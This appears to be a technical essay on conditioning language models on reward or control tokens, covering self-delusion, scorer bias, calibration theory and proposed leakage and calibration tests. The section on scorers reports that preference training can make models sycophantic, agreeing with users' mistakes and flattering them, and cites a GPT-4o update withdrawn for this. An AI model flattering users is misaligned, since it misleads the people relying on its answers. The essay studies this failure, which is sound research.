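Paster and colleagues propose a fix called ESPER, which groups episodes so that knowing an episode's group doesn't help predict how the environment will respond. It labels each episode with its group's average return and trains the model to act on that label. In the gambling game, the groups could be the three actions. A request for an average return of 1 would then always produce the safe action. The method needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its training can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

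*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) replaces the return with a learned summary of the rest of the episode. A training constraint removes from the summary any information that would help predict the next reward or state, given the history and current action. To act, the program samples many summaries, estimates the average return for each, and conditions on the one with the highest estimate. If the network fits its data perfectly, that estimate equals the average return the agent will earn.

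On a two-action problem like the one where no request helps, plain conditioning favored neither action, while Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible result. On FrozenLake, a grid where the agent often slips sideways, Dichotomy of Control did about as well as a decision transformer when the data came from a nearly expert player, and clearly better when the data were poor. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method still doesn't combine the good parts of different episodes.

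Either repair could label a guessing writer's text by its forecast, but not by whether the forecast came true. Forecasts of rain would get the label 0.3 and those of dry weather 0.7. After "Forecast: rain. Outcome:", the model would correctly give rain a probability of 0.3. But a user who requested the highest label would always get "dry". The label would contain the credence, and the probability of the answer would no longer reflect the chance of rain.

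The guarantee for Dichotomy of Control also assumes that each action leads to the same outcomes as often in use as in the data. This assumption fails if the people in the data knew something the model doesn't.

### Reading one's own output as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) studies this failure with a game in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model that learns from records of the expert playing, without being told where the prize is, correctly predicts that the expert is equally likely to open either box and that the box the expert opens will contain the prize.

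When the model makes the choice itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts the prize with certainty, because every opened box in its data had the prize in it. The true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion. The expert's choice was evidence about the prize, but the model's choice depends only on its own probabilities and a random draw.

Their solution is to treat the model's outputs as interventions. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what the model observes afterwards. Ordinary conditioning gives

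P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

When the model chose an action itself, the calculation must omit the factor P(a | θ), because the hidden fact did not influence the choice, but the observation still counts as evidence.

A second example shows how strong the delusion can be. An expert chooses among five slot machines, picking the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. If a model treats its own choice of a machine as the expert's, the odds that this machine is the best, compared with any other, rise sixfold. A failure to pay out should then cut those odds to a third. The net effect is to double the odds, so each time the model chooses a machine and loses, it becomes more confident that the machine is the best. In one run of 20 rounds, the model chose the same wrong machine 19 times and won five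 times. When its choices were treated as interventions, it moved towards the best machine in all three runs shown.

The same error occurs in the weather example even without a control token. The table compares three groups of writers. In every row, the actual chance of rain is 0.30 if the model wrote the forecast.

| Writers | Forecast of rain, good branch | Rain after "Forecast: rain", unmarked branch | Rain after "Forecast: rain", good branch |
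|---|---|---|---|
| Guess rain 30% of the time | 0.155 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Right on 90% of days of each kind | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Always right | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |

Well-informed writers bring the good branch's forecast closer to a credence, but they also make the unmarked branch more wrong about what follows the model's own forecast. A good token doesn't remove this delusion. It makes the prediction of the outcome less accurate in the first two rows and doesn't change it in the last. The token also causes an error when the forecast comes from someone else. If a user pasted in a forecast written by a person who is right 90% of the time, the unmarked branch's 0.79 would be correct, but the good branch would still give 1.

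Ortega and colleagues make a general version of this point about goals and returns. Choosing a goal to condition on is an action, so the model draws false conclusions about hidden facts if it treats the goal as an observation. They add that self-delusion matters little when the observations already reveal the hidden facts. If the prompt included a detailed weather report, the writers would have little private knowledge, and the model's own forecast would shift its prediction less. The error from the good token would remain as long as the weather was uncertain.

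A model can learn to treat its own outputs correctly if an expert is available during training. The model acts, the expert reveals what they would have done in that situation, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action. Ortega and colleagues show that a model generally cannot learn this from a fixed set of demonstrations of any size, such as an ordinary text corpus, because nobody can ask the expert about situations the model has created.

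In simulated problems, a program can supply the labels instead of an expert. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, trained models on tasks such as pricing, where the simulator can compute the best action even after a history that the model produced. Every label is correct, so all the a_k equal 1, and the ideal network's probability for an action is its credence that the action is best. This case favours the forecasting view, but it requires a source of correct answers for every training situation.

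Another remedy is to retrain the model on its own actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) demonstrates self-delusion in decision transformers on simple games, even when they are conditioned on a goal. Retraining reduced it, and the paper proves that repeated retraining eliminates it in the limit. In the weather example, the model's own forecasts contain no private knowledge, so if it were retrained on them and the real outcomes, the unmarked branch would learn that rain follows 30% of its rain forecasts. The good branch would still give the matching outcome a probability of 1, because the good token there means that the forecast matched the outcome.

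### Scorers that reward agreement or confidence

Few scorers can check every answer against the truth. For other scorers, let s_jk be the chance that an answer of k gets the good token when the truth is j. Then

P(says k | good) ∝ Σ_j P(truth is j) · P(says k | truth is j) · s_jk

For a perfect judge of correctness, s_jk is 1 when k = j and 0 otherwise, which gives the first formula again. If the scorer ignores the truth, s_jk depends only on k, and the right-hand side reduces to P(says k) · s_k. The truth then affects the probabilities under the good token only through what the writers said.

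Suppose the scorer passes 90% of forecasts that agree with the user and 45% of those that don't, regardless of the actual weather. With the guessing writers, the good branch gives rain a probability of 0.46 if the user has predicted rain and 0.18 if the user has predicted dry weather, although the chance of rain is 0.30 in both cases. Both probabilities are still perfect predictions of the text that this scorer passes.

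*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that human raters in one of Anthropic's preference datasets were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. It also mentions that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimizing against a reward increases agreement with users' mistakes when agreeing answers are overrepresented among the original model's high-reward answers. Similarly, agreeing answers are more common in the good branch than in the corpus exactly when they pass more often than average. For RLHF, the paper proposes finding the distribution closest to the usual optimum that agrees with users no more than the original model did. A developer using conditional training could instead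 change the scorer so that agreement alone no longer earns the good token.

If raters prefer confident wording, that preference changes how the model's text expresses uncertainty. Suppose that on the same mornings, 20% of writers say "It will certainly stay dry" and 80% say "It will probably stay dry". If raters rate 80% of the first kind and 40% of the second as good, the confident version makes up a third of good text. A reader who takes "certainly" literally will be wrong on 30% of those days, but checking the token probabilities against good text would not reveal the problem.

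## Measured calibration with the good token present

A limited search of work on tagged pretraining found no study that compared a model's probabilities, given the good token, with observed frequencies in held-out good text. The existing evidence is indirect. It comes from experiments that measured other properties of conditional training and from calibration tests of models without control tokens.

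### What studies of tagged pretraining measured

Developers rarely publish calibration results for any kind of language model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found no calibration results, though they say they may have missed isolated cases.

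The closest statement about a reward-conditioned model comes from Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of web text, and in one version they put a score from 0 to 5 for educational value before most documents. They call the model's distribution after such a label "faithful", meaning free of distortion and miscalibration, and say that guidance destroys this property. The first claim is consistent with the log-loss argument, but they state it as a premise without measuring it.

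Their tests measured accuracy, not calibration. Requesting a quality score of 5 raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 46.6% to 47.0%. Those benchmarks already supply a probability for each answer and a record of which answer is right, which is all a calibration score needs, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out about benchmarks in general.

Castillo and colleagues used another language model to judge how strongly their model expressed a requested feature. A model that exaggerates the feature can score higher than one that expresses it only as much as real text with the same label. The researchers also cut up and rejoined their training documents to make the text harder to predict from what came before, so that the model would rely more on the labels. The model's probabilities should therefore match this spliced text, which isn't quite the same as ordinary text.

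A low overall training loss would be weak evidence too, because a label can reduce the loss only by the amount of information it carries. If 5% of sentences have a good token and the rest have a bad one, this control token carries at most 0.20 nats per sentence (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). In a sentence of 25 tokens, ignoring the control token would raise the loss by less than 0.01 nats per token. A six-level score carries at most 1.79 nats per document, or under 0.002 per token in a document of 1,000 tokens. This may be why Fan and colleagues saw no clear change in the training curve when they added quality scores.

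### The 2023 experiments

Korbak and colleagues trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. This is tiny by current standards, but they published enough detail to check some consequences of the forecasting view.

On the toxicity task, the average score of 4,096 samples fell from 0.0141 for an ordinary model to 0.0011 for the conditional one. The conditional model's samples also had a narrower vocabulary (lower token entropy). Neither result measures calibration, because the researchers didn't compare the samples with held-out text that had the good token.

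The researchers also used LAMBADA, a benchmark that tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The conditional models were slightly more accurate than ordinary ones on both tasks where the researchers ran it. This suggests that conditional training didn't damage prediction in general, but last-word accuracy doesn't measure calibration.

Their main measure of general ability looks more like a calibration test, because it uses the model's probabilities after the good token. They drew 4,096 samples from GPT-3, a much larger model, put the good token in front of each, and estimated the KL divergence from GPT-3 to the conditional model. But they did not remove the samples that the scorer would mark bad.

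A perfect good branch would give a probability of zero to any sentence that the scorer marks bad, so one such sentence in the GPT-3 samples would make its divergence infinite. A network that ignored the good token would get a much lower divergence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours models trained like GPT-3, without constraints on what they write. They use it to detect lost ability, such as repetitive output, and it seems reasonable for that purpose.

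### Text that a perfect good branch would never write

The published numbers allow a more direct check. The scorers were fixed programs, so a perfect good branch would never write a sentence that they mark bad. Any such sentence is leakage, and running the scorer on samples is enough to find it.

For toxicity, a sentence got the good token only if its score was at most 0.00056. The samples' scores averaged 0.0011, about twice that limit, so some samples must have exceeded it.

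The average doesn't show how many samples contribute to the excess. The total excess over 4,096 samples is about 2.2 points, and a single sample can contribute almost 1. All of it could come from three extremely toxic samples or from a slight excess in nearly every sample.

The check also doesn't match the training conditions:

- The classifier scored each sample as a whole, although it had scored the training text one sentence at a time. Several sentences that pass separately might fail together.
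- Only the first sentence of each sample directly followed a good token, so later sentences may have leaked for lack of their own.
- The sampling settings (a temperature of 0.7 and the top 90% of the probability) probably hid some leakage.

The personal-information task gives a clearer result because its threshold was zero. A sentence got the good token only if the detector found nothing in it, so any score above zero indicates leakage. The conditional model's score of 0.0013 means the detector found about one item in every 770 characters. The missing tokens in later sentences could still explain part of this leakage. The leaks may also be harmless, since the detector counts the names of people, organizations and places, possibly even "Canberra".

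Korbak and colleagues also searched for prompts that made the models misbehave, and these results are harder to interpret. One of the worst prompts for the conditional model was a list of five email addresses. The model's responses contained about one item of personal information per 17 characters, roughly what it would produce by continuing the list. But the prompt followed a good token, and in training no sentence with an email address had a good token. The input was therefore contradictory, and log loss had never determined what should follow it.

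Log loss penalizes leakage only weakly. If a share ε of what the network writes after the good token is bad, the extra loss on good text is at least −log(1 − ε), which is 0.105 per sentence for ε = 0.1. If only 5% of sentences have the good token, eliminating the leakage would lower the average loss over all sentences by about 0.005. A network could therefore have a nearly optimal training loss and still write a bad sentence one time in ten when a user asks for good ones.

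Zero leakage wouldn't show that a model is calibrated either. A model that answered every prompt with "Thank you." would never leak, but it would predict good text very poorly.

### Why log loss tends to produce calibrated answers

The strongest evidence for the forecasting view comes from models without control tokens. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are calibrated about the meaning of their answers as well as about single tokens. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The model's confidence was the share of samples in the largest group. In a calibrated model, this share matches how often the largest group is right.

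Their theorem connects this kind of calibration to log loss. For any model, set of questions and way of grouping answers, the model is perfectly calibrated on its top answers exactly when no adjustment of the following kind would lower its log loss. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every text in the most probable group by e^t, where t can depend only on the model's confidence, and then renormalizes.

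A single level of confidence is enough to show why. Suppose that on some set of questions the model has confidence c and is right a share a of the time. The adjustment changes its average log loss by

log(1 − c + c·e^t) − a·t

At t = 0, the slope of this expression is c − a. If the model is overconfident, the slope is positive, so a slightly negative t lowers the loss. If it is underconfident, the slope is negative, so a slightly positive t lowers the loss. If c = a, the slope is zero, and no adjustment helps because the expression is convex.

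When confidence is 0.7 and accuracy is 0.6, the best adjustment, t = −0.44, lowers the confidence to 0.6 and the loss by 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues expect training on log loss to find such easy improvements.

The theorem is exact, but concluding that a real network is calibrated requires two further assumptions. The first is that pretraining leaves no improvement that the network could easily have learned, at least on questions like those in its training data. The second is that this adjustment is easy to learn. To make it, the network must be able to predict fairly well which answer it will give, and how often, before it writes the first word. Nakkiran and colleagues prove weaker versions of these steps and present the full mechanism as a conjecture.

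They tested it in more than 650 evaluations, using models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from two mathematics datasets and two trivia datasets. Each prompt included five worked examples, and they sampled all answers at a temperature of 1. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated in nearly all cases when they answered directly, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

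Base models became underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. On the easier problems, their most common answer was nearly always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. This fits the conjecture, since a model that has to work out an answer can't predict it in advance.

The researchers also trained small add-on networks to predict a model's final answers directly from the question. On grade-school mathematics, models whose answers were easy for these networks to predict were also better calibrated. This check is useful because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

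### Adding a control token to the prompt

The theorem applies unchanged to a good branch, with good-marked text as the population and the good token as part of the prompt. The branch is calibrated on its top answers exactly when no simple adjustment would lower its loss on good-marked text.

A control token makes one part of the argument easier. Nakkiran and colleagues note that a model can be calibrated on several kinds of text at once if it can easily distinguish them, and the token explicitly labels which kind each text is.

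The leakage check is also a special case of the theorem. If we group texts by the scorer's verdict instead of by meaning, there are only two groups, passing and failing. Every text in the good-marked population belongs to the passing group, so the branch's confidence in passing should be 1. If it is 0.9, the 10% leakage is its calibration error, and shifting probability towards passing text would lower the loss. To make that shift, the network has to estimate at each word how likely the finished sentence is to pass. This should be easy for insults but may be harder for a rule that depends on how the sentence ends.

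Other parts of the argument become weaker. The adjustment that reduces the loss by 0.023 per question would reduce it by only about 0.001 on average if it applied only to the 5% of cases with a good token, so training may not produce it.

The questions also have to resemble the training data. A trivia question preceded by a toxicity token does so only if the corpus contained similar questions with tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their result to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because it isn't typical of pretraining text. Their result also covers only the most likely answer, so a good branch could be calibrated for that answer and miscalibrated for all the others.

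Training for too long could also harm calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that language models are better calibrated than many image classifiers because developers usually stop training a language model before its loss on new text starts to rise. Partly because labelling is expensive, Castillo and colleagues labelled only 54 billion tokens and trained on them nearly ten times to reach 500 billion. Repetition on this scale doesn't necessarily harm calibration, but it makes reporting the loss on held-out labelled text more important.

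*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that log loss can teach a network to match a stated condition. The researchers asked models for random numbers from a named distribution, such as a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4, and the models did this badly at first. The researchers then fine-tuned 12 models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on prompts followed by numbers drawn from the right distribution.

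One version of the training used ordinary log loss on sampled answers, as conditional training does. On types of distribution the models hadn't seen in training, the typical error fell by a factor of two to four. A second version, which gave the models the exact target probabilities, did about as well. So log loss on individual examples can teach a network the frequencies for a condition, and the skill can extend to new conditions. Some error remained, though, and these prompts describe the target distribution in words, which a good token doesn't do.

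### Calibration after reinforcement learning

Whether reinforcement learning damages calibration is an older question. Nakkiran and colleagues cite 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues as evidence that larger base models are better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. They cite the same work and OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report for the finding that RLHF often makes calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe the GPT-4 report as an exception whose example OpenAI's later reports didn't follow.

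The newer experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues mostly agree. Many of the models trained further after pretraining were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. In a comparison of three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the base version and a version with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated. The third version, which had both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), was much worse calibrated. DPO trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. The theorem would lead us to expect this pattern, because supervised fine-tuning uses log loss and DPO doesn't.

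Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) give exact figures for a similar comparison in *Know When You're Wrong*. They started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, and trained it further in three ways on the same data. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label for multiple-choice tasks, and as the probability of "Yes" when the model was asked whether its own answer was correct for open questions. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks.

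| Further training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but ECE fell in both cases. They attribute the fall to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy when a model is overconfident. Confidence did become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but only under DPO.

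The starting model had already had some reinforcement learning, so these figures don't compare a model with and without it. Supervised fine-tuning produced a large gain, but its training data included the same "Is this answer correct?" questions that the researchers later used to measure confidence, so the model had direct practice at the test.

Before further training, the miscalibrated model was nearly always almost certain either that its answer was right or that it was wrong. They let it look up information whenever its confidence was below a threshold, and raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of trivia questions with a lookup only from 25.0% to 30.6%. So the model's confidence lay between those values on only about 6% of questions. After supervised fine-tuning, it lay between them on about 82%.

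All these tests compare confidence with truth, so they don't directly show whether reinforcement learning produces a conditional distribution. Suppose a well-calibrated base model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.3. Raters know no more than the model, and they approve each answer with those same probabilities. Conditioning exactly on approval raises the top answer's probability to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 0.845, but that answer is still right only 70% of the time. KL-regularized fine-tuning with the log approval rate as the reward and β = 1 would ideally give the same 0.845, and so would a good branch.

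A model can therefore condition perfectly on the good token and still be overconfident about what is true. Overconfidence can come from the scorer, from a small β, or from a network that did not fit its target distribution. A fair comparison between the good branch and a tuned model would use the same scorer for both and test them on the same good text.

### Supervised fine-tuning can also change calibration

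The theorem doesn't guarantee that supervised fine-tuning preserves calibration, even though fine-tuning uses log loss. A network that goes through a small dataset many times can lower its loss on that dataset while its loss on new text rises, and its calibration can then get worse.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested this with six models, three tasks and 12 ways of calculating confidence, or 216 combinations. After fine-tuning, the measure of quality was worse in 112 cases (43 of them statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 of them significant). In runs of ten epochs (full passes through the training data), the measure fell by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

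The paper uses "calibration" to refer to the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how well confidence ranks outputs from worst to best. Halving every confidence score would leave this ratio unchanged but could ruin calibration in the sense used here.

The nearly even split may also result from how entropy was scored. In the table of results, average token probability and average token entropy have opposite signs and almost equal sizes for all 18 combinations of model and task, such as 0.209 and −0.208 for one model's translations. High entropy means low confidence, so we would expect this pattern if the researchers hadn't reversed the entropy scores. In that case, an improvement in one score would appear as a decline in the other. The sizes of the changes would still be meaningful, but the counts of better and worse cases would not.

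Despite these problems, the results are a good reason to test every saved version of a model instead of assuming that log loss keeps it calibrated. Testing is especially important for developers who add control tokens during fine-tuning, since they often use less data and repeat it more.

### A direct test of the good branch

A direct test would start with documents the model didn't see in training. The researchers would split and score them as they did the training text, with the same threshold. If 5% of sentences pass, they would need about 200,000 sentences to get 10,000 good ones.

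They would then measure each branch's log loss on text with its own token and compare it with the loss of an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same corpus. If the scorer is fixed, Bayes' rule implies that every good sentence should be 1/P(good) times as likely in the good branch as in the ordinary distribution. With P(good) = 0.05, the good branch's loss should be lower by log 20, or 3.0 nats per sentence. The expected difference is smaller where the preceding text already makes a good sentence likely. A much smaller difference than expected would mean that the network had learned only part of what the token stands for.

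To measure reliability separately, the researchers would group each branch's next-token predictions by stated probability and check how often those tokens occur in the held-out text. They should include unlikely tokens as well as the most likely one, and report separately on contexts where good sentences are rare. They could do the same for whole answers, using Nakkiran and colleagues' method. A separate check against true answers would show how much the scorer's standard differs from truth.

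To measure leakage, researchers would put a good token before every sentence and sample at a temperature of 1, without removing unlikely words. They would let each sentence finish and score it separately. If none of 10,000 independent sentences failed, the true leakage rate would very probably be below 0.03%.

These measurements are most useful together, as three extreme cases show. The table again assumes that 5% of sentences are good and that the context provides no information about the token.

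| Model after the good token | Log loss on good text, compared with an ordinary model | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast of good text | 3.0 lower per sentence | 0% |
| Ignores the token | Same | 95% |
| Always writes one safe sentence | Far higher | 0% |

Leakage alone can't distinguish the perfect forecast from the model that always writes one safe sentence, but log loss can.

The last part of the test would fine-tune the ordinary model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a good sentence and 0 for a bad one. The researchers would adjust β until the tuned model's samples pass as often as the good branch's, then compare the two models' log loss and reliability on the same good text. With this reward and a small β, both models have nearly the same ideal distribution. Similar results would support the view that fine-tuning also conditions. If the tuned model did much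 worse at the same pass rate, it would be getting its reward by narrowing what it writes.

Korbak and colleagues couldn't get competitive results from reinforcement learning at their scale, so this comparison may need a larger model. The other measurements wouldn't need one, and a model of 124 million parameters is now cheap to train. Korbak and colleagues also released their code and datasets.

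## Whether predictions without a token stay calibrated

People sometimes want a reward-conditioned model to predict how a text is likely to continue, whether or not the scorer would approve. In the capital of Australia example, the right probability for Canberra is then 60%, its share of all text, rather than 78.3%, its share of good text. An ordinary language model learns the 60% directly. A conditioned model can produce it in two ways, each of which depends on a choice the developers made before training.

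### Omitting the token or summing over tokens

The obvious way is to leave the token out and use the unmarked branch. Suppose the developers leave a random share u of segments unmarked. The loss then includes the term

−u · Σ p(x) log q(x | no token)

which is smallest when the unmarked branch matches the whole corpus. If every segment has a token, u is zero and the loss puts no constraint on the unmarked branch.

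When almost every training sentence has its own control token, as in the models of Korbak and colleagues, the user also has to rescale the probabilities. A control token opened 99% of their training sentences, so at the start of a sentence a well-fitted network gives the two control tokens about 99% of its probability and all ordinary words the other 1%. Unless the user removes the control tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, the network will seem to predict every unmarked sentence badly, because each one adds an extra loss of log 100, or 4.6 nats.

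The other way is to run the network once with each control token and add the predictions, weighting each by the probability the network assigns to its token. This requires no unmarked training text, but the network must have learned to predict the control tokens, so the training loss has to include them.

The weights also have to change within a sentence. Suppose the network assigns probability 0.9 to a good sentence, and the sentence then opens with words that are 36 times as common in bad sentences as in good ones. The probability that the sentence is good falls to 0.2. If an insult comes next in half of the bad sentences with this opening and in none of the good ones, the probability of an insult should be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The original weights would give 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

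With one token per document, the sum requires two runs of the network. With one token per sentence, the sum for a 20-sentence text covers over a million possible sequences of tokens. To generate text, a user can avoid the sum by letting the model write its own token before each sentence and deleting the tokens afterwards. The samples then have the right frequencies if the network fits its data, but this method doesn't give the probability of a particular text.

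Richer labels make the sum even harder to compute. Peysakhovich and Berman, whose labels list up to 25 properties of a molecule, note that a full sum needs one run per possible label. For their guidance method, they sum over a small sample of labels from the training data, which weights each label by its overall frequency instead of its probability given the molecule so far. Guidance also requires unconditioned probabilities, so they dropped properties from the labels during training. They mention dropping whole labels, but the procedure they describe always keeps at least one property, so it isn't clear how often the model was trained without any properties in the label.

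Castillo and colleagues added a second loss that trains their model to predict which of its 844 features the next segment will have. When no user sets the features, the program switches on the ones with the highest predicted probabilities, about a dozen on average, and marks a similar number of the least likely ones as absent. To match the weighted sum, a feature that appears in 30% of continuations should be on in 30% of samples, but here its rank decides how often it is on. The model also predicts each feature separately, so it doesn't estimate which ones occur together.

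### A coherence test

If the developers omit tokens at random, both methods estimate the same corpus frequencies, so comparing them tests the network without requiring a scorer or a list of correct answers. A researcher would calculate the probability of each sentence in held-out text without tokens both ways and look at the difference between the two log probabilities.

Suppose the weighted sum gives Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne their true shares of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, while the unmarked branch gives them 0.75, 0.22 and 0.03. The unmarked branch then has the higher average loss on held-out text, 0.88 compared with 0.82 for the weighted sum.

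The unmarked branch could be better on some sentences and worse on others, which the average difference in loss would not show. The researcher should also record how large the differences are, and report them separately for short and long contexts.

Agreement between the two results is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both come from the same network, which could give Canberra a probability of 0.75 both times and be wrong. A network that passes this test still needs to be checked against real frequencies.

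The nearest published comparison comes from music generation. *Live Music Models* (2025) reports that, when generating without labels, a model trained with its labels sometimes missing produces worse samples than a model trained entirely without labels. Having the model predict the labels before the music narrows the gap. This favours predicting the labels first, but the comparison measures sample quality, not the accuracy of probabilities.

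### How much text developers leave unmarked

Korbak and colleagues found that leaving a random 1% of training sentences without a token slightly improved the fit to GPT-3's text and had a negligible effect on how well the model's own samples scored. They conjecture that these sentences make text without tokens less unfamiliar to a conditionally trained model.

The finding doesn't directly concern the unmarked branch. For toxicity and personal information, each GPT-3 sample of up to 64 tokens began with a good token, so only its later sentences lacked one. The test shows that the model handles missing tokens in the middle of a text a little better, but it doesn't measure how well the model predicts a text with none.

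A user who types an ordinary paragraph without tokens gives the network a kind of context that was almost absent from its training. The corpus for these two tasks had 1.95 million documents. If each sentence has an independent 1% chance of being unmarked, about 19,500 documents open with an unmarked sentence, about 195 with two in a row, and about two with three. The network may still do well by generalizing from marked text, but the training loss barely measures whether it does.

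Google's PaLM 2, a much larger language model from 2023, used control tokens for toxicity on only a fraction of its pretraining data. Korbak and colleagues cite its good results on toxicity as a follow-up to their own work. Most of PaLM 2's pretraining text was presumably unmarked, which should help its predictions when no token is given. But those predictions would reflect the whole corpus only if Google chose the marked text at random, and *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open training corpus, notes that the PaLM 2 report has too little detail to reproduce the method.

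In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) labeled documents with web domains, such as en.wikipedia.org, instead of scores. They put the domain before every document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. The table compares this with other ways of training a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens. Each result is an average over ten benchmarks, with no domain in the prompt.

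| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| No domains | 55.7% |
| Domains on every document | 50.3% |
| 90% with domains and 10% without, mixed throughout | 56.4% |
| Domains for the first 90% of training, none for the last 10% | 56.7% |

The 50.3% shows what can happen when u is zero. A tenth of the training text was enough to fix the problem. The differences among the other three rows are small, and each model was trained only once.

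These scores measure accuracy. The closest thing to a measure of the predicted probabilities is perplexity on validation text, which was 13.3 for the model with the token-free final phase and 13.2 for the ordinary model, a difference of less than 0.01 nats per token. The model's overall predictions were therefore nearly as good, although this average could hide errors in particular contexts.

A token-free final phase gives the network long unmarked passages, which leaving a scattered 1% of sentences unmarked can't do. But the loss no longer covers marked text during that phase, so training stops keeping predictions on marked text accurate. In this case, conditioning still worked to some extent, since putting an invented domain suited to each benchmark before the questions raised the average score from 56.7% to 57.2%.

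With reward tokens, the final phase would also contain bad text without a bad token. By default, the model would then produce bad text as often as it appears in the corpus. A forecast should match the corpus in this way, but developers who add the tokens to make a model safer may not want that.

Gao and colleagues excluded the domains from the loss because including them slightly hurt performance in early experiments. The model therefore has no trained probabilities for the domains, so the weighted sum can't be used as a check.

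### An experiment with artificial grammars

The closest direct evidence comes from *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025), which measured the calibration of conditioned models on unmarked text. The researchers used strings from artificial grammars, so they knew exactly which were correct.

Each string starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces it with two or three symbols, further rules replace each of those in the same way, and after five levels the string has 32 to 243 symbols. Each level has two sets of rules, and a coin flip decides which set applies to the whole string. The five coin flips define 32 possible grammars.

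The metadata labels record the results of the coin flips. The researchers trained models with labels for the first one, three or all five levels (depths 1, 3 and 5). Half of the training strings began with these labels, and the rest began with uninformative mask tokens instead. The researchers also trained a comparison model with only masks (depth 0). The loss excluded the labels.

At test time, every model received only masks. The average loss was nearly the same for all four, and at each position in the string, from the first symbol to the fiftieth, their losses differed by at most 0.0005. The researchers plot the ECE of next-token predictions without printing the values. It fell during training with and without labels, and they found no significant difference. On both measures, conditioning does not seem to have harmed the unmarked branch.

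The researchers then gave each model the start of a string and let it write the rest. The table shows the share of completed strings that were grammatical.

| Depth of labels in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.810 | 0.834 | 0.816 | 0.834 |
| 1 | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 0.884 | 0.878 | 0.856 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.824 |

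The models with three or five labels almost always failed after five tokens. The model with three labels had caught up after ten tokens, and the model with five labels after 25.

The test was lenient because it accepted strings that combined rules from different grammars. The failing models produced strings that even the combined rules did not allow, so their errors were worse than confusing one grammar with another.

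Higuchi and colleagues explain the failure with the same sum over labels. Without labels, a model has to infer from the prompt which rules apply and then predict the string from those rules. They argue that training with labels makes the prediction easier to learn but the inference harder. To check this, they trained simple classifiers to read the coin flips from the networks' internal states. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on the models with three or five labels, but they did notably better on the model without labels. By 50 to 100 tokens, most of the gap was gone.

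### How average calibration can hide the failure

A model can be calibrated without using the evidence in its prompt. Suppose two grammars are equally common. The symbol "a" comes next 90% of the time in one and 10% of the time in the other, and the prompt reveals which grammar applies. A model that uses the prompt gives "a" a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, while one that ignores it always gives 0.5. Both have an ECE of zero, but the first has an average loss of 0.33 and the second 0.69.

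Averaging over positions can also hide errors. In a string of 100 tokens, a calibration gap of 0.20 on the first five would add at most 0.01 to the overall ECE.

Neither point fully explains the grammar results, because the losses were also nearly equal, even at the start of the string. So the conditioned models predicted real strings about as well as the ordinary one did. They went wrong only when they continued from their own output, which neither loss nor ECE on real strings measures.

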